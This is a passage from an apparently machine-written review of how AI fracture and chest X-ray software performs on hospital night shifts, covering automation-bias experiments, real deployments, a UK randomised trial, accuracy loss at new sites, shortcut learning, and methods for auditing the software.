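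This is a reason to keep doctors and train them in when to believe the software's flags. People are most useful where the software is weak. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a product on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle and unusual in shape. The software alone was right in 74.8% of examinations, radiologists alone in 83.4%, and radiologists using the software in 90.7%.

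### What readers do with a wrong answer

AI errors are too rare to study easily, so some experimenters plant them. In the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the AI was simulated. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to win the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

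*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false alarms affect people reading brain scans. Nine readers looked at scans with and without marks on harmless vessels that resembled an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery.

| Experience of reader | Mammograms rated correctly when AI was right | When AI was wrong | Harmless vessels rated unremarkable without AI | With a false AI mark |
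|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both experiments, wrong advice did more harm to less experienced readers, which is a concern for a service that leaves the night to its most junior staff. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice. The mammogram figures overstate the harm, though, because they compare wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice, so some of the fall in accuracy comes from losing the help of right advice.

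Neither experiment used X-rays of the kind an emergency department takes at night. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) did use chest X-rays in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. They placed boxes on the films by hand and presented them as AI output. Three radiologists read 180 films. One of them read seven of 12 healthy films correctly without boxes, but two of the 12 when each had a false box. On 12 films where the nodule was left unmarked, the same radiologist found eight nodules without the supposed AI output and two with it. With the boxes, the other two radiologists made one and two more errors on the healthy films, but were no worse at finding the unmarked nodules.

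The radiologist who followed the boxes so closely was also the fastest, typically spending about five seconds on films with a correctly marked nodule while the others took 13 to 15. If the paper lists the readers in order of experience, this was the one with five years' experience, not the beginner. The numbers are rough, because there were only 12 films of each kind and the session with boxes always came first, but they suggest that an average can hide one reader who has effectively let the AI do the reading.

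Whether advice is wrong may matter more than where it comes from. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label, so replacing AI with a colleague's hurried opinion would not remove the risk.

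Clinicians can read an image correctly and still mismanage the patient by following a wrong AI estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, trainees saw incorrect AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A surgeon might likewise see free gas on an X-ray but wait because the software had marked the film as normal.

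In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, an AI would improve overall accuracy if it were right more than about 26% of the time. Students lost more from wrong advice, 9.6 points, so for them the AI would have to be right more than about 42% of the time. Any product on sale should easily exceed both thresholds. But overall accuracy gives equal weight to misses and false alarms, and on films that did show disease, students were 3.4 points less accurate after seeing the AI's feedback.

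### Explanations, confidence and training

Developers often propose adding explanations to the AI's results so that clinicians can tell good results from bad ones. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment with clinical vignettes in which researchers deliberately biased the AI. Clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with the biased predictions and 63.9% of the time when explanations were added, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations were meant to expose the bias, but most clinicians evidently did not spot it.

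Showing how confident the software is seems more promising, since doctors would know which results to doubt, but the evidence is still to come. *Evaluating how artificial intelligence affects clinicians’ decisions when interpreting wrist X-rays*, a study in the ISRCTN registry, will compare a plain label and heat map with a display that also shows the model's confidence and the image quality. Clinicians in the study record their own reading before they see the AI result. A hospital could require the same at little cost, and would then at least know what the doctor thought unaided.

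Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed AI training worked through diagnostic cases with a chatbot's recommendations. Those given some flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given none. The cases did not involve reading images.

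Nobody has settled whether the pressure of a night shift makes clinicians defer more to AI. AuntMinnie quotes an editorial predicting that time pressure will compound the errors. But *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists became more attached to their own wrong estimates when the AI agreed with them, and time pressure weakened that effect. Neither is strong evidence, because the editorial only makes a prediction and estimating the share of tumour cells on a slide is a very different task from reading a chest X-ray at night.

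### Is the clinician an adequate safeguard?

Defenders of AI-assisted reading argue that the AI's errors matter less because the final decision belongs to a clinician, who can examine the patient and dismiss a mark the AI has made on the X-ray of a wrist that does not hurt.

Clinician review is a good safeguard against the software's false alarms, at least when the staff are experienced. It protects much less against misses, because an unmarked image doesn't prompt a second look. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an experiment in which unassisted radiologists had a sensitivity 32% higher than radiologists using the AI on cancers that the AI had missed. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from AuntMinnie, quotes researchers who want vendors to concentrate on reducing misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms themselves.

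The most useful numbers come from a study of lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), because the AI's errors were real, not planted. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of them, so the pathologists caught at most 27 of the errors (23%). But in 81 of those 93 readings, they had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 correct diagnoses changed to match an AI error, while 477 wrong ones became correct with the AI's help.

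The software did far more good than harm, but the pathologists were still poor at catching its mistakes, because they mostly got the same cases wrong. If the same is true of X-rays, a hospital can reasonably give its emergency doctors AI, but it would be wrong to tell patients that the doctor will catch the AI's mistakes.

The bedside examination is the strongest part of the safeguard, but it remains largely untested. The readers in Anderson's study, for example, had no information about the patients. The protection an examination adds must depend on the injury. A patient with a rigid abdomen, or a hip that will not bear weight, needs a scan whatever the software shows. A patient with a small pneumothorax may be breathing comfortably and show no such sign. For that patient, a radiologist's review the next morning is a more dependable check than a doctor who has just seen the software find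 nothing wrong on the X-ray.

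## What happened when hospitals used AI on night shifts

To find out whether AI makes nights safer, hospitals have to count what goes wrong on real shifts with and without it, because experiments on stored images cannot settle the question. Very few hospitals have done this, and nearly all the results concern broken bones.

### Ten months of nights in Milan

The closest example of a night service without a radiologist is at Galeazzi-Sant'Ambrogio, a specialist orthopaedic hospital in Milan where a radiologist is present for only 12 hours a day. Albano, Vignati and colleagues (2026) studied its emergency department in *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs*. At night, an orthopaedic surgeon with five to 30 years' experience, supported by trainees, reads the X-rays and decides on treatment. A radiologist reviews all the X-rays the next morning. If the surgeon and radiologist disagree, they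 fill in a form together and enter the patient in a register, and the hospital can call the patient back.

From September 2024 to January 2025, the surgeons read X-rays without AI. In February 2025, the hospital installed BoneView, the product used in FRACT-AI. From then until the end of June, the surgeons could open a marked copy of each X-ray within a few minutes.

The hospital recalled 31 of 13,813 patients (0.22%) before it introduced BoneView and 27 of 14,842 (0.18%) after. If the software made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 42% of the time (p = 0.42). The surgeon had missed the fracture entirely in 16 of the recalls before BoneView and 13 after. In most of the others, the surgeon had seen the fracture but misjudged it, for instance by taking a displaced fracture for an undisplaced one.

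The recall changed the treatment of nine of 13,813 patients in the first period (about 0.07%, or one in 1,500) and seven of 14,842 in the second (about 0.05%, or one in 2,100). Albano and colleagues give these rates as 0.0006% and 0.0005%, which is about 100 times too low, evidently because they put a percent sign after a proportion. Such changes are still rare at the corrected rates, so the mistake does not overturn their argument that the software had little effect on treatment.

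None of the recalled patients needed an operation that the surgeon had not already planned. All 16 whose treatment changed had fractures that could heal without surgery. Albano and colleagues conclude that their results do not support using the software on orthopaedic night shifts.

### Why the Milan result settles so little

The recall rate was 19% lower with BoneView than without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% lower to about 36% higher. To detect a true reduction of 19% reliably, the hospital would have to keep counting recalls for about ten years.

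The surgeons also missed very little that the software could have caught. They specialise in injuries and work in an orthopaedic teaching hospital. Ambulances take patients with multiple serious injuries to a general hospital nearby. Albano and colleagues suggest that less experienced doctors might gain more from the software. The Milan study could not test this, because no inexperienced doctor worked there alone.

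The before-and-after design is another weakness, since the two periods covered different months and so different patients. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026), a study from Budapest, shows how much that can matter. It compared radiologists' reports from November 2023, when they had no AI, with reports from February 2024, when they could choose to consult BoneView. The radiologists found 89% of fractures in November and 90% in February, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But BoneView on its own found 87.8% of the fractures in November and 93.5% of those in February.

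The February fractures may have been easier to see. Gurabi and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had become more robust, but that is less likely, because they name only one version of it and an unchanged program doesn't get better at finding fractures. If the mix of patients can change the software's sensitivity by six points in three months, it could easily account for four recalls in Milan.

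The Budapest radiologists were also free to ignore the software, and their February reports left out 57 fractures that it had marked, because they either did not open the result or did not believe it. Albano and colleagues do not report how often the Milan surgeons did the same.

In Milan, the radiologist who checked the X-rays in the morning could also see BoneView's marks. This is the most awkward problem with the comparison, because it could have biased the results in either direction. A mark might lead the radiologist to recall a patient they would otherwise have cleared, which would make the AI period look worse. Three patients came back for extra X-rays in that period, compared with none before, and BoneView had marked the suspicious places. The surgeon could see the same marks the night before and had presumably discounted them. But the surgeon and the radiologist might both miss a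 fracture that BoneView had not marked. That fracture would never enter the register, and the AI period would look better than it was.

Albano and colleagues argue that this does not weaken the study, because other research has found that readers detect more fractures with AI. But if a radiologist detects more fractures in only one of the two periods, the periods are harder to compare.

The number of patients is also puzzling, because it works out at about 95 X-rayed patients a night, which is high for one department that treats minor injuries. If the totals include daytime patients, the true recall rate at night is higher than 0.2%, although the comparison between the periods would change little. Albano and colleagues also do not report how many patients had an unnecessary cast or scan because of a false mark, so the results leave out harm the software may have caused.

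### Children's X-rays in Leipzig

In Leipzig the night readers were surgical trainees, so the software had more errors to catch. Deffaa and colleagues also used a better design, switching the software on every second day from April to September 2025 and counting how often the radiologists corrected the trainee's diagnosis the next day. Whether a child breaks a wrist does not depend on whether the software is on that day, so the two groups should have been much alike.

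The table compares the results with those from Milan. The risk ratio is the risk with AI divided by the risk without it, so a ratio below 1 means the risk was lower with AI. The Milan ratios are calculated from the published counts.

| | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan: patient recalled | 31 of 13,813 (0.22%) | 27 of 14,842 (0.18%) | 0.81 (0.48–1.36) |
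| Milan: recalled for a missed fracture | 16 (0.12%) | 13 (0.09%) | 0.76 (0.36–1.57) |
| Milan: treatment changed | 9 (0.07%) | 7 (0.05%) | 0.72 (0.27–1.94) |
| Leipzig: diagnosis corrected next day | 35 of 405 (8.6%) | 15 of 262 (5.7%) | 0.66 (0.37–1.19) |
| Leipzig: treatment changed | 8 (2.0%) | 1 (0.4%) | 0.19 (0.02–1.53) |

Every ratio is below 1, but every interval includes 1. Combining the Milan recalls with the Leipzig corrections gives a ratio of about 0.74, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.09. This estimate is crude because the two hospitals counted different outcomes in different patients, but it makes a modest benefit more likely than none. Deffaa and colleagues estimated an 86% probability that AI reduced corrections in their department.

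The error rates are about 40 times as high in Leipzig as in Milan. Some of that gap reflects the trainees' inexperience and the difficulty of reading growing bones. Some must also come from how errors were counted, because an error in Milan counted only if someone wrote it in the register, whereas the Leipzig researchers counted every correction from the daily conference. If the Leipzig difference is real, the software saves about one child in 35 from needing a corrected diagnosis. In Milan, it saves about one patient in 2,400 from being recalled.

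The number of children whose treatment changed fell from eight to one. This is the most striking result, but it is based on nine children. Deffaa and colleagues counted operations, new or stopped medication, and longer changes of cast or splint together and give no breakdown, so it is unclear whether any of the nine needed surgery.

Trainees using the software did not become noticeably less cautious. They consulted a senior doctor about 12.5% of children with AI and 14.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and rated their confidence the same. These results give little support to the worry the Munich experiment raised. Children spent a little over two hours in the department either way.

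Only 667 of the 1,515 eligible children took part, because the family had to give consent during the visit. Trainees may have found consent hardest to arrange on the busiest nights, when mistakes are perhaps most likely. The marked copies also went into the image archive that the radiologists used, so the radiologists who checked the readings in Leipzig may have been able to see the AI result, as the checker could in Milan.

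Deffaa and colleagues doubt that a larger trial would be worth the effort in a university hospital, given how small the benefit seems. That looks too pessimistic, because about 2,500 children would be enough to test a fall from 8.6% to 5.7%, and the department sees that many eligible patients in ten months. The researchers accept that hospitals with fewer specialists may have more to gain. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review, similarly finds that the benefit of such software varies between clinical settings.

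### What the software's own mistakes would have meant

In Milan and Leipzig, a doctor read every X-ray. A hospital that wanted to rely on the software alone would need to know what happens to the patients whose fractures it misses. In *From subtle breaks to missed diagnoses*, Al Hajaj, Soliman and colleagues (2026) studied this at Kettering General Hospital in England. They compared RBfracture, made by the Danish company Radiobotics, with the radiology reports on 2,054 limb X-rays taken at all hours in January and February 2024.

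RBfracture missed 54 of 563 fractures (9.6%) and marked 58 that were not there. Fifty of the missed fractures were subtle or barely displaced, most often in the wrist and hand. Almost all the false marks came from arthritis, children's growth plates and artificial joints.

| What happened to the patient | Fractures the software missed | False marks |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture clinic or other outpatient visit | 33 | 31 |
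| CT or MRI | 8 | 8 |
| Sent home or treated without surgery | 10 | 9 |
| Admitted to hospital | 3 | 6 |

(The outcomes of the false marks add up to 54, so four patients are unaccounted for.)

Al Hajaj and colleagues treat the misses as the more dangerous errors and the false marks as a waste of resources, but the outcomes they report cannot establish this. A radiologist had reported each of the 54 fractures, so the left-hand column covers patients whom a person had diagnosed correctly and does not show what would have happened if the software had been the only reader. Nobody knows whether the six patients with false marks were admitted because of them, since an elderly person may need a bed after a fall even if nothing is broken.

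At this rate, software reading the X-rays on its own would have missed nearly one fracture a day in a single district hospital. Al Hajaj and colleagues report that some of the missed fractures needed surgical fixation, but do not say how many.

A Singapore study, *Deploying artificial intelligence in the detection of adult appendicular and pelvic fractures*, found far fewer misses. Quek, Nickalls and colleagues tested software on limb and pelvis X-rays taken after hours in an emergency department. Its sensitivity was 98.9%, similar to that of radiologists, and it gave the right answer in 85.9% of cases. Overall accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, so specificity must have been below 85.9%, which means the software wrongly flagged more than 14% of patients without a fracture.

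Quek and colleagues expect savings in money, staff and time, but call them potential. The savings depend on a doctor still being there to dismiss the AI's false alarms, because each one that goes unchecked may lead to an unnecessary cast.

### Nights when the software is down

A hardware failure can leave a hospital without its AI software, however accurate that software is. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran their own program on every chest and rib X-ray from the emergency department of MacKay Memorial Hospital in Taipei between 1 April and 2 July 2023. On 27 April, an overloaded graphics processor stopped the program. It stayed off for 14 days, until the hospital had replaced the hardware, and 3,610 examinations, about 16% of the total, had no live result.

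No patient came to harm, because Huang and colleagues hid the program's results from the clinicians throughout. A hospital that relied on such a program at night would have been without it for two weeks.

The hospital in Leipzig had similar failures. Its software was unavailable on about 16 of the roughly 90 days when AI was scheduled, because of failed hard drives, firewall problems and accidental server shutdowns. In both hospitals the failures involved ordinary computer equipment, which is likely to take longest to repair at night, when technicians are off duty. Two research projects cannot establish how reliable commercial services are in general.

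The danger of an outage depends on what the software replaced. Doctors in Milan or Leipzig would read X-rays as they had before, but a hospital that had cancelled its contract with remote radiologists would have no second reader. Staff may also not notice the failure, because an X-ray without a box looks the same whether the software found nothing or never received the image. The Leipzig software labelled negative films "no fracture", which makes a missing result easier to spot.

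When the Taipei program was working, it typically took 10.6 seconds per image, while the radiologist's report took 3.3 hours. Measured against those reports, it found 74.5% of the examinations with rib fractures, but only 24% of its flags were correct. A doctor using it would have had to dismiss about three false flags for each correct one.

The reports were an imperfect standard, however, because some of the program's apparent false alarms were real fractures. Huang and colleagues picked out 11 patients whose X-rays the program had flagged, whose reports mentioned no fracture and who had also had a CT scan. CT confirmed a fracture in seven of them, and emergency doctors had also missed six of those seven. The team chose these cases as illustrations, so the proportion is not a reliable estimate of how often the reports were wrong.

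### The British randomised trial

A trial in England should provide much better evidence on fractures. Novak, Vaz and colleagues (2026) describe the trial, SAMURAI-Fracture, in *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*. It tests RBfracture in emergency departments and minor injury units run by four NHS trusts in the Thames Valley. They say it is the first randomised trial to measure the clinical and economic effects of fracture software in emergency care.

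The trial randomises three groups of hospitals, rather than individual patients, to begin with the software on or off, and each group then switches every month for six months. Each hospital is therefore compared with itself, and seasonal changes in injuries affect the results both with and without the software. The software version stays the same throughout, and the statistician who analyses the results will not know which months had AI. Doctors may learn from the software's marks and keep reading X-rays differently after it is turned off, so the analysis allows for an effect that carries over from one month to the next.

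The main outcome is whether a patient has an unnecessary contact with the health service because of a wrong diagnosis, such as a return visit for a missed fracture or a trip to the fracture clinic for a fracture that does not exist. The researchers plan to include 45,000 patients and follow each for 30 days. They expect 5.5% to have an unnecessary contact without AI and designed the trial to detect a fall to 4%.

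*UK’s first randomised controlled trial of AI-assisted fracture detection in ED launched* (Oxford University Hospitals, 2025) reports that the trial received approval in October 2025. Recruitment began in January 2026. The registry entry, *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department* (ISRCTN, 2026), lists 30 July 2026 as the last day of enrolment and 31 December as the completion date. No results seem to have appeared yet. Radiobotics, which makes the software, is paying for the trial.

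If unnecessary contacts fall, British hospitals will have good evidence that the software spares patients wasted journeys. But the combined outcome could fall even if doctors missed as many fractures as before. In FRACT-AI the software improved specificity more than sensitivity, so the drop might come from fewer patients without fractures going to the fracture clinic. The registry lists recalls for missed fractures as a separate outcome, which is more important for judging safety at night.

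The trial will not settle whether using AI at night is safe unless the researchers also compare nights with days. They plan to compare types of department, types of fracture and age groups, but not times of day. Hospital records normally include arrival times, so the comparison should be possible, and with 45,000 patients it might be informative.

As in Milan, the people who write the final reports can see the AI marks, and no independent panel will settle disagreements. A radiologist, a reporting radiographer or another trained reader also reports on every patient's film. The trial can therefore measure what AI adds to a service with that check, but not what happens without it. ISRCTN also lists an NHS trial that uses the same on-and-off arrangement to test several AI tools on different kinds of images.

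### Patients who need an operation

We know of no study in which a hospital let AI read emergency X-rays alone at night and then recorded what happened to the patients who needed surgery. The Moscow chest software worked alone, but only on preventive check-ups. SAMURAI-Fracture will count hospital admissions, but neither its protocol nor its registry entry lists operations or time to surgery as an outcome.

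The Milan result is reassuring about experienced orthopaedic surgeons whose work a radiologist checks in the morning. With or without AI, they made no known errors that led to an unplanned operation, so the study could not have detected a reduction in such errors. These errors do occur at other hospitals; in Nijmegen, 27 of the missed fractures needed surgery.

None of these hospitals used AI at night to look for free gas in the abdomen or a pneumothorax, so the evidence for those uses still comes from accuracy tests and reader experiments.

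Hospitals could fill part of this gap without putting anyone at risk by running the software without showing clinicians its results, as Huang and colleagues did. A group of hospitals could record the software's result for every night-time chest X-ray over a year or two, then check how many of the patients who went to theatre it would have cleared. To learn whether a flag gets patients to theatre sooner, hospitals would need a trial like the British one, with the time from X-ray to operation as its main outcome.

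## Why accuracy can fall after a tool is installed

Hospitals usually buy AI software based on tests on other hospitals' patients. Their own patients may be older or sicker, their X-ray machines may come from a different manufacturer, and both can change over the years. The software may then make more mistakes than it did in the tests, and a hospital with no radiologist at night has little chance of noticing.

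### How large the fall usually is

Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 deep-learning studies published between 2015 and 2019. In 77 of them, results on the developers' own data could be compared directly with results on data from elsewhere. Performance was 6% lower on average on the outside data. The change ranged from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%, and 17 of the 77 studies reported a loss of more than 10%.

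If a 6% fall took sensitivity from 90% to about 85%, misses would rise by half, from 10 to about 15 in every 100 positive cases. Kelly and colleagues suspect that disappointing results went unpublished, so the true average fall may be larger. However, the figure is a poor guide to a fracture product on sale today, because the models are old, two-thirds of the 535 studies used MRI or CT, and the most common task was outlining an organ or a tumour.

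Newer work suggests a smaller typical fall, with some bad exceptions. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found six CT and MRI studies from 2022 onwards that tested a model on data from where it was developed and on data from elsewhere. The area under the curve fell by a median of about 0.03. The paper's table gives little support for its conclusion that specificity suffers most. Of the four studies that reported specificity, two found a rise and one found a fall of one percentage point. The fourth tested software for detecting broken necks in older injured patients, and its specificity fell from 94% to 70% while its sensitivity hardly changed. That study included only 50 patients without a fracture, but a fall of that size would mean five times as many false alarms.

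Hospitals that check their own software should use more than a single accuracy figure. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* compared a chest X-ray program with a radiologist in primary care. The program's overall accuracy was 95%, but its sensitivity was only 48% (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). Each condition was absent in most patients, so the program could miss about half of the abnormalities and still be right nearly all the time.

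### The same software in four hospitals

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested one product at one fixed threshold on X-rays from 940 adults at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. All the patients had also had a CT scan. For fluid around the lung, sensitivity ranged from 69% to 91% between hospitals, and specificity ranged from 81% to 95%.

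The published ranges imply that one hospital, in Istanbul, had the worst result on both measures. The software found nine of the 13 patients with fluid there and wrongly flagged about 54 of the 286 without it, so only one flag in seven was right. At the other three hospitals together, it found 157 of 184 and wrongly flagged about 45 of 457. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, but the false-alarm rate was nearly twice as high in Istanbul, which is much harder to put down to luck. (The paper's own significance tests are no help. They give a tiny p-value for differences in pneumothorax sensitivity, although the software missed only two of 21 cases in all.)

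The product's manufacturer is also in Istanbul, so distance from the developer does not explain the result. Basar and colleagues list possible causes, including different machines, image processing and patients, but could not separate their effects. Raising the threshold in Istanbul would have reduced false alarms but increased misses. A hospital in that position needs different software or a retrained version.

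### Films of patients too ill to stand

Radiographers use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, tested two commercial products on 1,707 X-rays from a hospital in Ankara, 329 of them taken with portable machines. The table shows their results for fluid around the lung.

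| | Sensitivity, standard films | Sensitivity, portable films | Accuracy, standard films | Accuracy, portable films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 85.6% | 82.6% | 86.8% | 78.0% |
| Product B | 72.3% | 44.7% | 89.6% | 66.8% |

A hospital that compared the two products on standard films might choose B for its higher accuracy, then find that B missed more than half of the cases among the hospital's sickest patients. B's larger training set (about 4 million X-rays, compared with just over 300,000 for A, according to the manufacturers) did not prevent this. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues could not disclose the product names, so a hospital cannot look up whether it owns B.

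A pneumothorax is harder to detect when the patient lies flat, because much of the air collects low in the chest. Nakamura and colleagues found that the Fujifilm product detected 69.5% of pneumothoraces in the upper part of the lung but only 37.5% in the lower part.

### Conditions that are too rare to learn or test

Training reduces a network's average error over all the training images, so a rare condition has little influence on the result. If one training image in 10,000 shows free gas, a network that never detects it is still right about free gas in 99.99% of the images. Developers can counter this by collecting extra examples, but only for conditions they have thought of. Rarity may be why none of the report-writing models compared in Seoul found any of the ten cases of miliary nodules.

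Ordinary tests rarely expose the problem. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* reports that the software had an overall sensitivity of 96.9% on 500 consecutive chest X-rays. A senior radiologist had identified 600 findings on those X-rays, but none was free gas. The 96.9% is therefore no evidence of how well the software detects perforations, although a buyer could easily assume it is.

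A local trial may include no cases of a rare emergency, so it can't show whether the software would detect one. Basar and colleagues studied 299 patients from an Istanbul hospital, and none had a pneumothorax. Before relying on the software for a rare emergency, a hospital would have to test it on confirmed cases from other hospitals, preferably including X-rays taken with portable machines.

### Recognising the chest drain instead of the pneumothorax

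Networks learn whatever separates the labels, and in many image collections a chest drain separates them very well. Doctors treat a large pneumothorax by putting in a drain, then take more X-rays to check on it. Many images labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a plastic tube, which is easier to recognise than the faint edge of a lung. Researchers call relying on such a feature shortcut learning.

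*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) measured how chest drains affected AI detection of pneumothorax on X-rays of patients lying flat at a Munich hospital. Of 677 X-rays with a pneumothorax on one side, 75% also showed a drain, compared with 13% of 2,302 X-rays without a pneumothorax. An early prototype, trained on public images, had an area under the curve of 0.77 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.60 for those without. The prototype did no better than chance at distinguishing undrained pneumothoraces from healthy lungs that had drains.

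The tool's overall area under the curve (AUC) was 0.73. On the same films, a program that detected chest drains perfectly and ignored the lungs would have scored 0.81, so a respectable overall score can come entirely from detecting drains. Such a program would be useless at night because it would flag patients who had already been treated and miss new patients with a collapsed lung.

Rueckel's team then trained another prototype on images in which people had outlined the pneumothorax. The area rose to 0.89 with drains and 0.83 without, so the gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. The outlines may not explain all of the improvement, because the team also added images from several hospitals, including a few from the one where they ran the test. Still, outlining lets developers direct the network towards the disease without knowing what the shortcut is.

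Another group left out images with drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports areas under the curve above 0.94 for two systems developed this way, but they remain untested in patients with drains.

These are older research models, and current products may no longer depend on drains to detect a pneumothorax. In Nakamura and colleagues' 2026 study, 45% of the pneumothoraces that the software detected had a drain, compared with 42% of those it missed. If the software had depended on drains, the first figure should have been much higher. This is good evidence about one product, and a buyer can ask other vendors for the same comparison.

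### Unequal errors between groups of patients

A network can also use a patient's demographic group as a shortcut. Suleman and colleagues describe research by Yang's group showing that AI can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray. If a disease was more common in one demographic group at the training hospital, the network can treat signs of that group as evidence of the disease. It will then make more mistakes at a hospital where that pattern differs.

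Suleman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models underdiagnosed Black patients, and Nash and colleagues mention studies that found lower sensitivity in ethnic minorities. Neither paper gives the size of the gap. The evidence on age is more concrete. The neck-fracture software raised many more false alarms in older patients, and the visa-screening software cleared far fewer of their normal X-rays.

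Yang's group found that models that relied less on demographic cues tended to stay accurate and fair in new populations. Other researchers have tried to improve performance on outside data in general. In one study that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, adding artificial lesions to the training scans of a multiple sclerosis program raised its area under the curve on outside scans from 0.84 to 0.93. They also cite a study of 610,000 chest X-rays in which models trained jointly across five institutions did better on outside data than models trained at one. Neither result shows that the gaps between patient groups narrowed.

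Hospitals will struggle to find such gaps on their own. Suppose software finds 92% of fractures in four-fifths of patients and 82% in the rest, giving an overall sensitivity of 90%. In a test with 100 fractures, 20 would belong to the smaller group, and the software would miss three or four of those instead of the one or two expected at 92% sensitivity. A single hospital could not distinguish that difference from chance, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

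### One fault in many hospitals

When an emergency doctor misreads free gas as gas in the stomach, the mistake affects the patients on her shifts. Her colleagues may make the same mistake, since people with similar training share some blind spots, but not all of them will make it on the same films. Copies of a software version are identical and normally give the same result for the same image, so a fault in that version affects every hospital that uses it from the day it is installed. Running the image again, or sending it to another hospital with the same product, does not provide a second opinion.

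Suppose an update stops a product from detecting free gas on films from one make of X-ray machine, which 20 hospitals use. If each hospital sees 20 patients a year with visible free gas, the product now misses about 33 patients a month across all 20. Each hospital has fewer than two of these misses a month, so its staff might reasonably treat each one as an isolated error. Someone who collected reports from all 20 hospitals would spot the pattern quickly.

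A fault shared by several hospitals can also be fixed at all of them with one corrected version, while retraining hundreds of doctors takes years. But someone has to find the fault first. Buying a second product provides some protection, but less than buyers might expect, since all four products in a Danish test missed the same faint opacity.

### Checking software when nobody reads its images

Hospitals normally learn about misreadings when a radiologist's final report disagrees with the first one. Nash and colleagues point out that this check disappears if software clears X-rays that no radiologist will read. They doubt that reports of harm can replace it, because staff seldom report incidents involving medical devices. In addition, a patient whose disease the software missed may go to another hospital, or come back so much later that nobody connects the illness to the earlier X-ray.

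Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists should re-read a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared. This could reveal a drop in accuracy if, for example, an update caused the software to wrongly clear about 20 of every 1,000 chest X-rays it clears each month (2%), up from about five (0.5%).

A radiologist who re-reads 100 X-rays a month would expect to find one error every two months before the update and two errors a month after it. Errors will sometimes be more frequent by chance, so the hospital needs a rule for when to investigate. The table gives three possible schemes, assuming that the radiologist catches every error in the sample.

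| X-rays re-read each month | Errors that trigger an investigation | Needless investigations | Average time to notice the fault | X-rays wrongly cleared in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 or more | One every 3 years | 3.8 months | 76 |
| 100 | 3 or more | One every 6 years | 3.1 months | 62 |
| 300 | 5 or more | One every 4 to 5 years | 1.4 months | 28 |

Re-reading 300 films a month at a minute each takes five hours, which most radiology departments could manage. The batch should also include some flagged films, unmarked, because a radiologist who expects only normal images may look less carefully. Nash and colleagues propose giving trainees cleared X-rays to report so that they keep seeing normal films. Those readings could provide another check.

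Auditors who re-read only the cleared films can calculate the negative predictive value. To calculate sensitivity, they also have to count the true findings among the flagged films.

Random re-reading also works badly for the rare emergencies that matter most at night. Suppose the update stops the software detecting free gas but changes nothing else, and ten patients a year have gas visible on their X-rays. All ten X-rays would be among the 12,000 that the software clears each year. Re-reading 100 a month would find one of the ten a year on average, and in about one year in three it would find none. It is far more efficient to list everyone who had surgery or a CT scan showing a perforation, then check whether the software cleared their earlier X-ray. With ten such patients a year, this would take an afternoon.

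Hospitals where a radiologist reads every X-ray in the morning already have the information they need to check the tool's accuracy, as long as the radiologist records an opinion before seeing the AI result.

### Drift, updates and outages

Performance can also decline gradually, even if the software has not changed since the hospital installed it. Engineers call this drift. Nash and colleagues attribute it to changes in the patients, the imaging equipment, the diagnostic criteria and the way radiologists write reports.

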